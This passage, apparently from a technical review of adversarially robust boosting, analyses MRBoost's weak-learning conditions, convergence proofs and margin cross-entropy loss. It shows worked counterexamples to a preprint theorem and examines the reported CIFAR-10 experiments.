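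That is correct, but weaker than it sounds. The argument doesn't depend on margin boosting maximising the margin. A method that found a perfect vote whenever one existed, even with a tiny margin, would be optimal in the same sense. Zhang and colleagues care about mild conditions because such conditions permit simpler base classifiers, which should overfit less. This is a reasonable hope, but the theorem covers only the training set.

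The claim also covers only weighted votes, and classifiers can be combined in other ways. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) arranges them in a cascade. At an input z, the first classifier predicts a label only if it would predict the same label at every point within epsilon of z. Otherwise z goes to the next classifier, which was trained on examples that the earlier ones could not handle.

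A cascade can be robust even when no weighted vote can. Suppose there are two classes, ten training examples that lie far apart, and ten base classifiers that are all right on the unperturbed examples. Classifier 1 gives the same answer everywhere within 2 epsilon of example 1, classifier 2 does so around example 2, and so on. At each example, however, a single perturbation fools the other nine classifiers. If the attacker chooses uniformly at random among these ten perturbed inputs, every classifier is right on one and wrong on nine, for a payoff of −0.8. The weak learning condition therefore fails, so no weighted vote can be robust.

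The cascade gets every case right. Let z be any perturbed version of example 1. A classifier answers at z only if it gives the same answer everywhere within epsilon of z, and otherwise it passes. Example 1 lies within epsilon of z, and every classifier is correct on example 1, so any classifier that answers at z is correct. Classifier 1 does answer, because every point within epsilon of z lies within 2 epsilon of example 1, where classifier 1 always gives the same answer.

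The cascade also needs something more from its members, which must each be robust at twice the radius on some share of the data. Blum and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided in general. Ordinary boosting works with robustness at epsilon if the learning method produces classifiers that are robust on more than half of whatever data it receives. At half or below, epsilon is not enough but 2 epsilon is. By their formula, going from 10% to 90% robust accuracy takes about 30 rounds. Unlike the guarantee for margin boosting, this one applies to unseen data. It assumes that the correct labelling is perfectly robust and that the cascade can check whether a classifier's prediction is constant around z, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

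### The stricter condition of greedy robust boosting

A year before margin boosting, Abernethy and colleagues had proposed a different condition for their own method, greedy robust boosting. Under it, a base classifier earns credit on an example only if it is right throughout the epsilon-ball, and it loses credit if any perturbation in the ball makes it name y′. For every distribution D over examples and wrong classes, some base classifier has to satisfy

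$$\Pr_{D}[\forall\delta:\,h(x+\delta)=y]\;\ge\;\Pr_{D}[\exists\delta:\,h(x+\delta)=y']+\tau$$

where δ ranges over the epsilon-ball. Any set of base classifiers that meets this condition also meets the one for margin boosting, with the same τ. To see this, take any distribution P over cases and ignore its perturbations, which leaves a distribution D. Some classifier has an edge of τ on D. It is right at least as often under P's particular perturbations as under all of them at once, and it names y′ no more often, so its edge on P is at least τ.

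The reverse does not hold because the stricter condition uses the worst perturbation for each member separately, as though the attacker could give each one a different image. In a real attack on an ensemble, every member receives the same altered image.

This reduces the problem to ordinary boosting. For each base classifier h, Abernethy and colleagues define a summary only at the unperturbed training inputs. It lists the true class if h is correct throughout the ball, along with every wrong class that some perturbation can make h predict. If an attacker can change h's prediction on a picture of a cat from "cat" to "dog" but never to "horse", the summary at that picture is just "dog". The payoff of h under attack equals the payoff of its summary without an attacker, so the existing theory of multi-class boosting applies unchanged.

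That theory gives ensemble weights for which, at every example and for every wrong class y′, the members that are right throughout the ball outweigh the members that some perturbation can push to y′. At any single perturbation, the true class gets at least the votes of the first group and y′ gets votes only from the second, so the true class wins. The reduction also avoids the problem with jumping votes, because there are finitely many examples and wrong classes and each payoff is 1, 0 or −1, which makes the game effectively finite.

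Checking a base classifier in this form takes a separate search for each wrong class, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Abernethy and colleagues therefore offer a one-against-all form that needs only one search per example. It gives a classifier 1 if it is right throughout the ball and −1 if any perturbation makes it predict any wrong class. This condition is stricter because the classifier has to be robust on more than half of the examples by weight, even with a thousand classes. A classifier that is robust on 30% of them, and that the attacker can push towards any particular wrong class on only 10%, would have an edge under the original condition but not under this one.

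The one-against-all form gives a stronger conclusion. If there is a classifier with edge τ for every weighting of the examples, then some weighted vote of the classifiers gives the true class at least (1 + τ)/2 of the total weight at every perturbed training input. Every other class then gets at most (1 − τ)/2, so the minimum robust margin is at least τ.

### An example that separates the conditions

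Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional problem to show that the two conditions differ. The only training example is at 0 and epsilon is 1, so the attacker can reach any point from −1 to 1. Each base classifier errs on one closed interval of width 0.1 and is right everywhere else. The interval can start anywhere from −1 to 0.9, so it always lies within the attacker's reach.

No base classifier is robust. Each gets −1 under the stricter condition, which therefore fails for every positive τ.

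A vote does very well, though. Spread the ensemble weight evenly over all starting positions, which cover a length of 1.9. At any given input, the classifiers that err are those whose interval contains it, and their starting positions cover a length of at most 0.1. So at most 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, of the weight is wrong, and the minimum robust margin is at least

$$1-2\times\frac{0.1}{1.9}=\frac{17}{19}\approx 0.89$$

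Nineteen classifiers do just as well if their error intervals don't touch. The attacker can then fool only one of them at a time, and the other 18 outvote it.

No vote does better, because every error interval contains at least one of the 19 points −0.9, −0.8, and so on up to 0.9. If the attacker picks one of these points uniformly at random, every classifier is wrong with probability at least 1/19. The value of the game is exactly 17/19. Zhang and colleagues state only that the condition holds with τ = 0.2, but their argument already gives 0.8, because it shows that for any distribution some classifier errs with probability at most 1/10.

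The example proves that a set of base classifiers can fail the stricter condition entirely and still support a vote with a large robust margin, but it doesn't show that neural networks behave this way. The example's classifiers are ideal for voting because each has a narrow weakness in a different place. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which pushes real ensembles towards the opposite extreme, where one perturbation fools every member and both conditions fail. Margin boosting's weaker requirement matters only to the extent that the members fail under different perturbations.

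### What one can check for real networks

Nobody can verify either condition directly for a realistic class of neural networks. Both conditions concern the best network in the class for every possible distribution, and training isn't guaranteed to find that network. The stricter condition also depends on whether a network makes an error anywhere in a ball. Abernethy and colleagues note that finding such an error is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

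They partly get around this with approximate checkers. An approximate checker finds an error within epsilon whenever there is one within epsilon/c, for some constant c of at least 1. Boosting with such a checker can still reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but only at the smaller radius epsilon/c. Efficient checkers exist for polynomial threshold functions and some two-layer networks, which are much simpler than the networks used in practice.

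It is easier to rule out 100% robust accuracy. For an l-infinity attacker, this only requires comparing every pair of training examples with different labels. If some pair differs by at most 2 epsilon in every colour value, the balls around the two examples overlap, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

A practitioner can also test networks that are already trained. Attack them, individually and in combination, save every perturbed input, and record how each network $h_i$ classifies it. These records define a finite game, which a linear program solves exactly:

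$$\max_{Q,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i Q_i\,u(h_i;c)\ge t\ \text{for every recorded case } c$$

Here the $Q_i$ are the ensemble weights, and t is the smallest payoff over the recorded cases. Because the program includes only the perturbations tried so far, the optimal t is an upper bound on the minimum robust margin that these networks can reach. If the optimal t is zero or negative, no reweighting will make them robust on the whole training set, and the ensemble needs new members. A positive value is provisional, since the next attack may lower it.

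The linear program also produces the distribution over recorded cases on which these networks do worst. Training another network on that distribution tests the weak learning condition for that distribution only. If the new network has a positive edge, the class has passed this test. If it doesn't, the class may be too weak, or training may have missed a network that would have worked, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

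Proving that the weak learning condition holds requires a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the margin over the whole epsilon-ball. If an ensemble has a certificate above zero for every training example, it has 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and by the equivalence its base classifiers satisfy the condition. However, the practitioner must already have such an ensemble to prove the condition this way, and the condition was meant to guarantee that one exists.

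## Solving the game one classifier at a time

The linear program above can only reweight already-trained networks. MRBoost, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, also trains the ensemble's members. It plays the game between learner and attacker repeatedly, adds one base classifier per round, and gives each classifier an equal vote.

### The algorithm

MRBoost keeps a weight on every case, meaning every combination of a training example (x, y), a wrong class y′ and a perturbation δ. All cases start with the same weight. Each round has two steps:

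1. Find the base classifier $h_t$ with the highest average payoff under the current weights $P_t$. The payoff u is the one from the previous section.
2. Give every case c the new weight

$$P_{t+1}(c)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{t}u(h_j;c)\Big)$$

where η is a positive step size and ∝ means "in proportion to", so the weights still add up to 1.

After $T$ rounds, the output is an equal vote of $h_1,\dots,h_T$. The same classifier can be chosen more than once, and one chosen in 30 of 100 rounds has an ensemble weight of 0.3.

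This update is called exponential weights, or Hedge. It multiplies a case's weight by $e^{\eta}$ when the new member predicts y′ and divides it by $e^{\eta}$ when the new member predicts y. The sum in the exponent is y's lead over y′ in votes so far, so the weight is largest where the current ensemble does worst.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the attacker in the six-voter problem has two options on each of the three examples: leave the input alone, or push all the faint features to the wrong side of zero. With two classes, each example has only one wrong class, so there are six cases. Of the three strong-feature classifiers, A is wrong on example 1, B on example 2 and C on example 3, whatever the attacker does. The faint-feature classifiers are right on every unperturbed input and wrong on every perturbed one.

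With η = 0.35 (half the natural logarithm of 2), the weight of a case the new member gets wrong doubles relative to the weight of a case it gets right. The table shows the total weight of each example's two versions.

| Round | Weights of examples 1, 2, 3 | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C | New member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A (tie) |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | B (tie) |
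| 3 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | C |

The perturbed inputs always carry half the weight, so the faint-feature classifiers have a payoff of zero in every round and never join the ensemble. After three rounds the ensemble is an equal vote of A, B and C, with a minimum robust margin of 1/3, the best possible. The weights are then equal again, and the cycle repeats.

Without the perturbed inputs, the faint-feature classifiers would have a payoff of 1 from the start and win every round.

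### Soft weights

Putting all the weight on the single case where the current ensemble does worst can go wrong in the same example, though it might seem simpler. Suppose A joins first. The worst case is now example 1 with its faint features flipped, and B and C tie because both are right on it. If B joins, examples 1 and 2 have one wrong vote each. If the attacker then goes back to example 1, B and C tie again, and B may join a second time. The worst case is then example 2, on which A and C tie, and A may join again.

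This can continue forever without adding C, and an equal vote of A and B has a minimum robust margin of zero. Breaking ties in C's favor would add it, but the procedure doesn't ensure this, because two classifiers that are both right on a single example are tied on it. With soft weights, examples 1 and 2 both have large weights in round 3, and C is the only classifier that is right on both.

Zhang and colleagues explain the soft weights through an optimisation problem that $P_t$ solves:

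$$\max_{P}\;\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}u(h_j;c)\Big]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_1)$$

The expectation term is larger when P puts more weight on cases that the ensemble gets wrong. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises P for moving away from the equal weights $P_1$. It is zero when P equals $P_1$ and ln N when P puts all its weight on one of the N cases. A large η weakens the penalty, so nearly all the weight goes to the cases the ensemble handles worst, while a tiny η keeps the weights almost equal.

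### AdaBoost as the case without an attacker

When epsilon is zero, the examples can't be perturbed, so each case is just a training example paired with a wrong class. With two classes, MRBoost then raises the weight of misclassified examples just as AdaBoost does, and with more classes it corresponds to AdaBoost.MR. Nock, Amid and Warmuth (2023) note in *Boosting with Tempered Exponential Measures* that AdaBoost itself follows from minimising the KL divergence over weights that sum to one.

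The two algorithms differ only in the step size. AdaBoost sets the step size each round to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the new member's payoff, and weights that member's vote in proportion to the step size. MRBoost uses the same step size in every round, so all members' votes count equally.

If only A, B and C are available and they join in that order, AdaBoost's steps are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. After three rounds, C has 47% of the vote and the minimum margin is about 0.05, compared with 1/3 for the equal vote. This is one small example, but it fits with Telgarsky's finding that AdaBoost gets closer to the largest minimum margin when its steps are smaller.

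### Why the vote approaches the best margin

The proof that MRBoost works uses the idea of regret from online learning, the study of repeated decisions. A player's regret is what the best single choice would have earned over all the rounds minus what the player earned.

The learner in MRBoost has no regret, because it sees the attacker's weights $P_t$ before it picks $h_t$. Let $v$ be the largest minimum robust margin that any weighted vote can reach. The previous section showed that for any weights on the cases, some base classifier has an average payoff of at least $v$, so $h_t$ has an average payoff of at least $v$ under $P_t$ in every round.

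The attacker commits first and does have regret. If it had stayed with one case throughout, the best choice would have been the case where the finished ensemble has its smallest margin. The regret after T rounds is therefore

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_t}\,u(h_t;c)\;-\;\min_{c}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(h_t;c)$$

The first sum is at least Tv. The last term is T times the minimum robust margin of the equal vote, written Q(T). Dividing by T and rearranging gives

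$$\mathrm{mg}_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q(T),S)\;\ge\;v-\frac{R_T}{T}$$

So the ensemble's shortfall from the best possible margin is at most the attacker's average regret per round.

It remains to show that exponential weights have small regret, which *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), a textbook treatment, calls "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". Suppose there are N cases, and let $W_t$ be the sum of their weights before rescaling, so that $W_1=N$. In each round, the sum changes by the average of $e^{-\eta u}$ under $P_t$. Since payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives

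$$W_{t+1}\;\le\;W_t\,\exp\Big(-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_t}u(h_t;c)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big)$$

After T rounds the sum is still at least as large as the weight of the worst case alone, which is $\exp(-\eta\min_c\sum_t u(h_t;c))$. Taking logarithms and combining the two facts,

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}$$

The first term is the cost of starting with equal weights on N cases when only one of them matters, and it shrinks as the steps get larger. The second is the cost of overreacting to each new member, and it grows with the steps. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which gives

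$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

The attacker's hard weights in the previous example correspond to a very large η. After the first round, the learner always classified the attacker's case correctly, so the attacker earned −1 per round. It would have earned about zero by staying on example 1 in every round. Its regret therefore grew in proportion to T, and its average regret per round did not shrink to zero.

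If the learner is imperfect and each $h_t$ falls short of the best payoff by at most β, the ensemble's shortfall grows by at most β. If every $h_t$ has a payoff of at least some τ > 0, as in the weak learning condition, the minimum robust margin is at least τ minus the average regret. This bound is positive after more than 2 ln N/τ² rounds, and the ensemble then has full robust accuracy on the training set.

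The attacker's weights, averaged over all the rounds, form a distribution that is nearly as hard for the finished ensemble as its single worst case. The best base classifier's payoff on any such distribution is an upper limit on the minimum robust margin of every vote. In the three-round example, the averaged weights of the three examples are about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, and C does best on them, with a payoff of 0.48. So three rounds are enough to show that the largest attainable margin lies between 1/3 and 0.48.

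The general bound is much weaker here. With six cases, three rounds and η = 0.35, it allows a shortfall of 1.9, although the actual shortfall is zero.

### A convergence rate based on volume

The derivation assumes a finite number of cases, but an epsilon-ball contains infinitely many perturbations. In the June 2022 preprint of their paper, Zhang and colleagues handle this by replacing the number of cases with a volume. Their Theorem 4 states that with n training examples, K classes and a step size of at most $1/(2\sqrt{T})$,

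$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{3\,\big|\log\big(nK\,\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal{B}(\epsilon))\big)\big|}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This bound has the same general form as the finite bound and uses the same argument from the two players' regrets. But the volume can't replace N, and there are reasons to doubt the bound even before checking it in detail.

The bound depends on the volume of the ball, which changes with the units of measurement, even though MRBoost itself does not. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, epsilon at 8/255 and colour values between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 65 billion rounds. In units where each colour value has a range of exactly 1 inside the ball, the volume is 1 and the same formula gives about 155,000 rounds. If the units make that range slightly smaller, so that nK times the volume equals 1, the logarithm is zero and the formula implies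 that a single round should produce a perfect ensemble. The bound also gets worse as epsilon shrinks towards zero, even though the attacker gets weaker.

A small case, worked out independently of the paper, shows that the bound is false. There is one training point, two classes and a ball of volume 1. MRBoost runs for T = 100 rounds with η = 0.05, the largest step that the theorem allows. There are three base classifiers, which err on separate regions of the ball:

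- A errs on a region of volume 0.000001.
- B errs on a region of volume 0.1.
- C errs on another region of volume 0.1.

In round 1, A has a payoff of almost exactly 1, while B and C have 0.8, so A joins. Each time A joins, the region where it errs gains weight by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, about 1.105, relative to the rest of the ball. By round 100 the region's relative weight has grown about 20,000-fold, but it started so small that it still holds only about 2% of the total. The regions where B and C err hold nearly 10% each. A therefore has the highest payoff in every round, and the output is 100 copies of A.

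The attacker can pick a perturbation in A's small region, where all 100 votes are wrong, so the minimum robust margin is −1, the worst possible value. An equal vote of A, B and C has a minimum robust margin of 1/3, since at most one of the three is wrong at any point. The shortfall is 4/3, or about 1.33, which exceeds Theorem 4's bound of 0.21. The bound in the preprint's appendix adds 1 to the logarithm, but that only raises the limit to 0.51.

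In this case, a few dozen more rounds at the same step size would be enough for B or C to join the ensemble, but the theorem still fails. Steps of at most $1/(2\sqrt{T})$ can raise a region's relative weight by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt{T}}$ over T rounds, so for any T there is a region small enough for MRBoost to miss. With 10,000 rounds, a region of volume $10^{-45}$ is small enough. The theorem's bound is then 0.02, while the shortfall is still 4/3. The theorem also permits much smaller steps, which are even worse.

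Regions this small are not unusual in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube half as wide as the ball in every direction takes up about $10^{-925}$ of the ball's volume.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The preprint's proof treats exponential weights as a procedure that adds random noise to every case's running total and then picks the highest. For the regret to be small, the noise must not be too low around the attacker's best perturbation. Zhang and colleagues bound the absolute size of the noise by the logarithm of the ball's volume, but this logarithm is roughly the noise's maximum over the whole ball. Within a region that takes up a share p of the ball, the maximum is typically lower by ln(1/p), and the noise at a single point has no lower limit.

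A correct bound has to include that share. *Bandit Profit-maximization for Targeted Marketing* (2024) proves one for exponential weights over a continuous interval. It compares the player with any distribution over the choices, and the starting cost is the KL divergence of that distribution from the uniform one, divided by η. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) has the same KL term in a bound for a different family of losses. For a distribution spread evenly over a region with share p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), so in MRBoost's game the shortfall on that region is at most

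$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{2}$$

For A's region, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so the correct bound after 100 rounds with this step size is about 2.8. A shortfall cannot exceed 2, so this bound guarantees nothing. If we knew p in advance, we could set η to 0.1, and about 2,800 rounds would guarantee a shortfall below 0.1.

Usually p is unknown, so results for continuous sets assume that the losses change gradually. *The Hedge Algorithm on a Continuum* (Krichene, Balandat and colleagues, 2015) proves that average regret goes to zero if all the losses share a Lipschitz constant and the set of choices satisfies a condition weaker than convexity. The Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on p. If the loss can't change much over a short distance, every perturbation close to the worst one is nearly as bad, so the bad region has some minimum volume. *Contextual bandits with surrogate losses* (2018)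 uses this step explicitly. Votes have no Lipschitz constant, so p has no such lower bound for them.

### The version in the proceedings

The text in the conference proceedings has a different Theorem 4. There, Zhang and colleagues assume a finite set of perturbations with |B| elements, set $\eta=\sqrt{\log(nK|B|)/T}$, and give the bound

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{\log(nK|B|)}{T}}$$

This matches the derivation above except for a slightly larger constant. They also state that the analysis "doesn't extend to the continuous case", because the payoff is discontinuous in the input. The three-classifier case exposes this problem, so the theorem in the proceedings version should replace the one in the preprint.

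For continuous balls, they suggest a workaround. A κ-cover is a finite set of perturbations such that every point of the ball lies within a distance κ of one of them. MRBoost can run on the cover, and "under mild assumptions" on the base classifiers, a solution for the cover is nearly a solution for the whole ball. With κ proportional to 1/T, they get a shortfall of order $d\log(nKT)/\sqrt{T}$ for inputs with d coordinates. (The finite theorem gives something better, with d log(nKT) under the square root.)

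The paper doesn't spell out the assumptions, which have to exclude classifiers like A. Suppose the ball is an interval of length 1 and the cover consists of points 1/100 apart. A is wrong only on an interval of length 0.000001, which fits between two of these points. A therefore makes no mistakes on the cover, so MRBoost picks it every round and the output has a margin of −1 on the full ball. The assumptions would need to guarantee that whenever an ensemble does badly somewhere in the ball, it does about as badly at some point of the cover. It isn't clear that this is a mild assumption for a neural network with thousands of inputs.

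According to a footnote, the cover is only for the analysis, since it would be far too large to use, and in practice one can run MRBoost on the original ball. The theorem does not apply to such runs, including the three-classifier case.

### Counting the rounds on a pixel grid

The finite bound still applies exactly to digital images, without any assumption about the classifiers, because colour values are whole numbers and each image therefore has a finite number of perturbed versions. With epsilon at 8/255, each value can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 possibilities, or fewer near 0 and 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it has at most $17^{3072}$ perturbed versions.

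The number is enormous, but only its logarithm counts:

$$\ln N\;\le\;\ln(50{,}000\times 9)+3{,}072\,\ln 17\;\approx\;13+8{,}704\;=\;8{,}717$$

The bound $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 after about 1.7 million rounds, or about 3.5 million with the constant in the proceedings. Nearly all of these rounds are due to the perturbations, since the same calculation without an attacker gives about 2,600.

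The grid covers an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file. Attacks in experiments usually work with floating-point numbers, which can fall between the grid points. The usual 32-bit format still allows only finitely many inputs, with at most $2^{32}$ possibilities for each colour value, so the requirement rises only to about 14 million rounds.

Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds, which gives a bound of 59 on the shortfall. This bound is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 2. The bound first drops below 2 after about 4,400 rounds. On their hardware, one pass over CIFAR-10 took 72 seconds with a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, and each round took 100 passes, or two hours. At that speed, 1.7 million rounds would take about 400 years on one graphics processor, not counting the extra time needed to attack a growing ensemble.

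The bound holds for the worst possible game, and real classifiers may need far fewer rounds, as in the six-voter problem, which needed three. But five rounds can be too few even when the base classifiers are ideal. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, where each classifier errs on a single short interval, the best margin is 17/19, or about 0.89. The attacker can always fool at least one member, so five equal votes can't do better than 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6. Getting within 0.1 of the best margin takes at least ten members. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether five networks on CIFAR-10 come close to the best attainable margin.

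Even one exact round is infeasible for networks, because it would require assigning weights to up to $17^{3072}$ versions of every image and then finding the best possible network for those weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both steps require too much computation. In their experiments, they replace the votes with a smooth loss and the soft weights with perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack.

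## Training neural networks for the robust margin

MRBoost.NN, the version of MRBoost for neural networks, also trains one network per round. A small change to a network's parameters usually leaves its vote on an image unchanged, so votes provide no gradient for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a smooth loss from the scores behind the votes.

The finished ensemble averages the networks' scores, so its margin can be any number, not just one between −1 and 1, and a network that produces larger scores has more influence on the result.

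### The margin cross-entropy loss

For a network with scores g, the ordinary cross-entropy loss for class y is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(g,y)=-g_y+\ln\sum_j e^{g_j}$$

This is close to zero when the score of class y is far above all the others. The margin cross-entropy (MCE) adds a second copy, with the sign of every score reversed and a wrong class y′ in place of y:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MCE}}(g,y,y')=\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(g,y)+\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(-g,y')$$

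Reversing the signs turns the lowest score into the highest, so the second term is small when y′ has by far the lowest score.

Suppose a network gives classes 0, 1 and 2 the scores 2, 1 and 0, and class 0 is correct. The cross-entropy is ln(e² + e + 1) − 2 = 0.408. MCE adds a second term, computed from the negated scores −2, −1 and 0. Against class 1, this term is 1 + ln(e⁻² + e⁻¹ + 1) = 1.408, for a total of 1.815. Against class 2, it is only 0.408 because class 2 already has the lowest score, and the total is 0.815.

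The table also shows how each loss would move the three scores in a gradient step of size 1, if the scores could move freely:

| Loss | Value | Class 0 (true) | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.408 | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| MCE against class 1 | 1.815 | +0.425 | −1.000 | +0.575 |
| MCE against class 2 | 0.815 | +0.425 | 0 | −0.425 |
| Average of the two MCE values | 1.315 | +0.425 | −0.500 | +0.075 |

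MCE against the closest rival pushes that rival down four times as hard as cross-entropy does, but it also pushes the other wrong class up. We can see why by writing the loss out:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MCE}}(g,y,y')=-(g_y-g_{y'})+\ln\sum_j e^{g_j}+\ln\sum_j e^{-g_j}$$

The bracketed term is the true class's lead over y′. The last term shrinks when the lowest score rises, whichever class has it. If class 2's score rises from 0 to 0.5, MCE against class 1 falls from 1.815 to 1.568, even though class 0 still leads class 1 by exactly 1.

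With two classes, the two terms of MCE are equal, so MCE is just twice the cross-entropy. It can make a difference only with three or more classes.

Zhang and colleagues mention the objection that a new loss is unnecessary because ordinary cross-entropy already leads to large margins. They reply that the known results concern linear classifiers with two classes. Lyu and Li's result for non-linear networks had made this reply out of date by 2022, but that result does not account for perturbations, so the objection still has limited force here.

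### Averaging over the wrong classes

Nearly all the experiments average MCE over every wrong class, which behaves rather differently from MCE against one class. With K classes, the averaged second term can't fall below ln(K − 1), a value it approaches when all the wrong classes have the same score and the true class is far above them. For ten classes this minimum is 2.197. For a network that gives every class the same score, as an untrained one roughly does, the term is ln 10 = 2.303. Training can therefore lower the term by only about 0.1, but the term can grow without limit if the scores of the wrong classes drift apart.

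The averaged term is therefore mainly a penalty on uneven wrong scores. This is connected to the margin because, for a given average of the wrong scores, the highest wrong score is smallest when they are all equal. The term also removes scaling up the scores as an easy way to reduce the loss. Multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by ten cuts cross-entropy from 0.408 to almost zero but raises the averaged MCE from 1.315 to 5.0. The argument that gradient training maximises a margin relies on a loss that goes to zero as the scores grow, so it doesn't directly apply here.

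It is unclear how strong this penalty was in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues' formula divides the sum in the second term by K − 1, but the PyTorch code they print divides it by both K and K − 1. This makes the second term K times weaker in the code than in the formula, or 10 times on CIFAR-10 and 100 times on CIFAR-100. For the three scores above, the formula gives 1.315 and the code gives 0.710. The version in the conference proceedings contains the same code, and Zhang and colleagues don't say in either version which weighting produced the results.

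### Four ways to pick the training cases

The exact algorithm weights all combinations of an example, a wrong class and a perturbation. MRBoost.NN draws a small batch of them at each training step, using what Zhang and colleagues call a sampler. They describe four:

- **Exponential.** This draws each case with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta\,\ell_{\mathrm{MCE}}}$, where the loss is that of the earlier networks' summed scores. It's the closest to the exact algorithm.
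- **Random.** This draws an example and a wrong class uniformly, then runs an attack to find the perturbation with the highest MCE against that class.
- **Maximum.** This draws an example uniformly, then looks for the wrong class and the perturbation that together give the highest MCE.
- **All.** This draws an example uniformly, then looks for one perturbation that maximises the sum of MCE over all the wrong classes. The new network trains on all those classes at that perturbation.

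Zhang and colleagues use the last of these by default. It adds little computation because one pass through the network gives the scores for every class. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took only one second longer than with ordinary adversarial training. The maximum sampler needs a separate attack for each wrong class. Drawing from the exponential distribution over a 3,072-dimensional ball is harder still, and they report no experiment with it, so the soft weights that the convergence proof depends on are untested.

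The preprint compares the other three samplers by training one ResNet-18 with each on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is hard to use. It reports a robust accuracy of 50.95% for the "all" sampler, 50.77% for the random one and 44.54% for the maximum one. The "all" row also lists a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) of 82.06%. Both of its figures are identical to those for plain adversarial training in the main results, where adversarial training with MCE and the "all" sampler has a clean accuracy of 81.13% and a robust accuracy of 51.86%. A copying mistake seems the most likely explanation.

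If 51.86% is the right figure, the "all" sampler beats the random one by 1.09 points instead of 0.18. But then the random sampler, at 50.77%, does no better than plain adversarial training. This is odd because its loss is on average the same as the "all" sampler's, except that each wrong class gets its own perturbation.

The maximum sampler comes closest to the minimum robust margin, since it searches for the strongest rival at the worst perturbation, but it performed by far the worst in the preprint. This may be due to the side effect in the table of scores, where always pushing down the current rival raises the other wrong classes, one of which then becomes the next rival. Zhang and colleagues dropped this row from the proceedings version but kept the questionable row for "all". They write there that the maximum sampler achieves good robustness but takes too much computation, and don't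 explain how that fits with the preprint's 44.54%.

### The new network under attack

The exact algorithm fixes the weights on the perturbations before training the new member, so the new member only has to resist perturbations that work against the earlier members. Zhang and colleagues found that training was more stable and converged faster when the attack also included the new network, which then has to resist its own adversarial examples.

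In the same paper, they broke a defence by Pinot and colleagues that trains one network adversarially and a second in the ordinary way on the first one's adversarial examples, then picks one at random for each input. This ensemble kept 60.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' attack, which targets the average of the two networks' scores even though the defence never averages them. An attack on the average of their probabilities, which is closer to what a random choice produces, lowered accuracy to 37.37%. A single adversarially trained network of the same design had 45.08%, so adding the second network made the defence less robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag, who had broken the defence independently, explain in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) that the second network has no robust accuracy.

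Each new network can start from random parameters or from the parameters of the network before it. Starting from the previous network's parameters lets the new network benefit from all the earlier training. It might also make the ensemble's members too similar, but Zhang and colleagues don't measure how similar they are.

### What the training leaves out

With the "all" sampler, round t trains the new network $g_t$ to minimise

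$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar\ell\big(g_t(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal B(\epsilon)}\bar\ell\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t}g_j(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\Big)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the averaged MCE. In the first round, this is ordinary adversarial training with a different loss. In later rounds, the attack targets the whole ensemble but the gradient step improves only the new network.

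Like the minimum robust margin, MRBoost.NN's objective uses the worst perturbation of each example (as far as PGD can find it), but it averages over examples instead of taking the worst one. An image that the ensemble keeps misclassifying is no more likely to be drawn than one it has classified correctly since the first round. The misclassified image may still produce a larger gradient, but only if the new network gets it wrong too.

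Drawing examples uniformly removes the extra weight that boosting puts on the examples A and B got wrong, which brought C into the ensemble in the six-voter example. A, B and C then have the same payoff of 1/3 in every round. A learner that always breaks the tie in favour of A ends up with copies of A and a minimum robust margin of −1. Earlier rounds influence the new network only through the perturbations, which don't affect A, B or C in this example.

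The convergence theorem therefore does not apply to MRBoost.NN, so the method has to be judged by its experiments. A practical reason to use the average is that a single mislabelled image can determine the minimum.

### MCE on single networks

Zhang and colleagues first tested MCE without boosting. They trained single ResNet-18 networks for 100 passes over the data, using a ten-step PGD attack with epsilon at 8/255, and tested them with a twenty-step attack (PGD-20). They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

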